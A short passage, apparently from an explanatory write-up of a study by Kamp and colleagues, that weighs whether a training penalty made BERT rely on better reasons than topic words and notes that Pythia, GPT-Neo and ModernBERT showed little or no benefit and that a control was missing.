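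This pattern fits the idea that accuracy improves because the model relies on better reasons, since the penalty helped most where topic words stop being useful. But only BERT showed this pattern. The two text-generating models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, did not benefit, and ModernBERT improved only slightly and inconsistently on familiar topics. Kamp and colleagues also didn't train on random words for comparison, so the penalty could have produced part of BERT's gain on new topics by limiting overfitting to the old ones.
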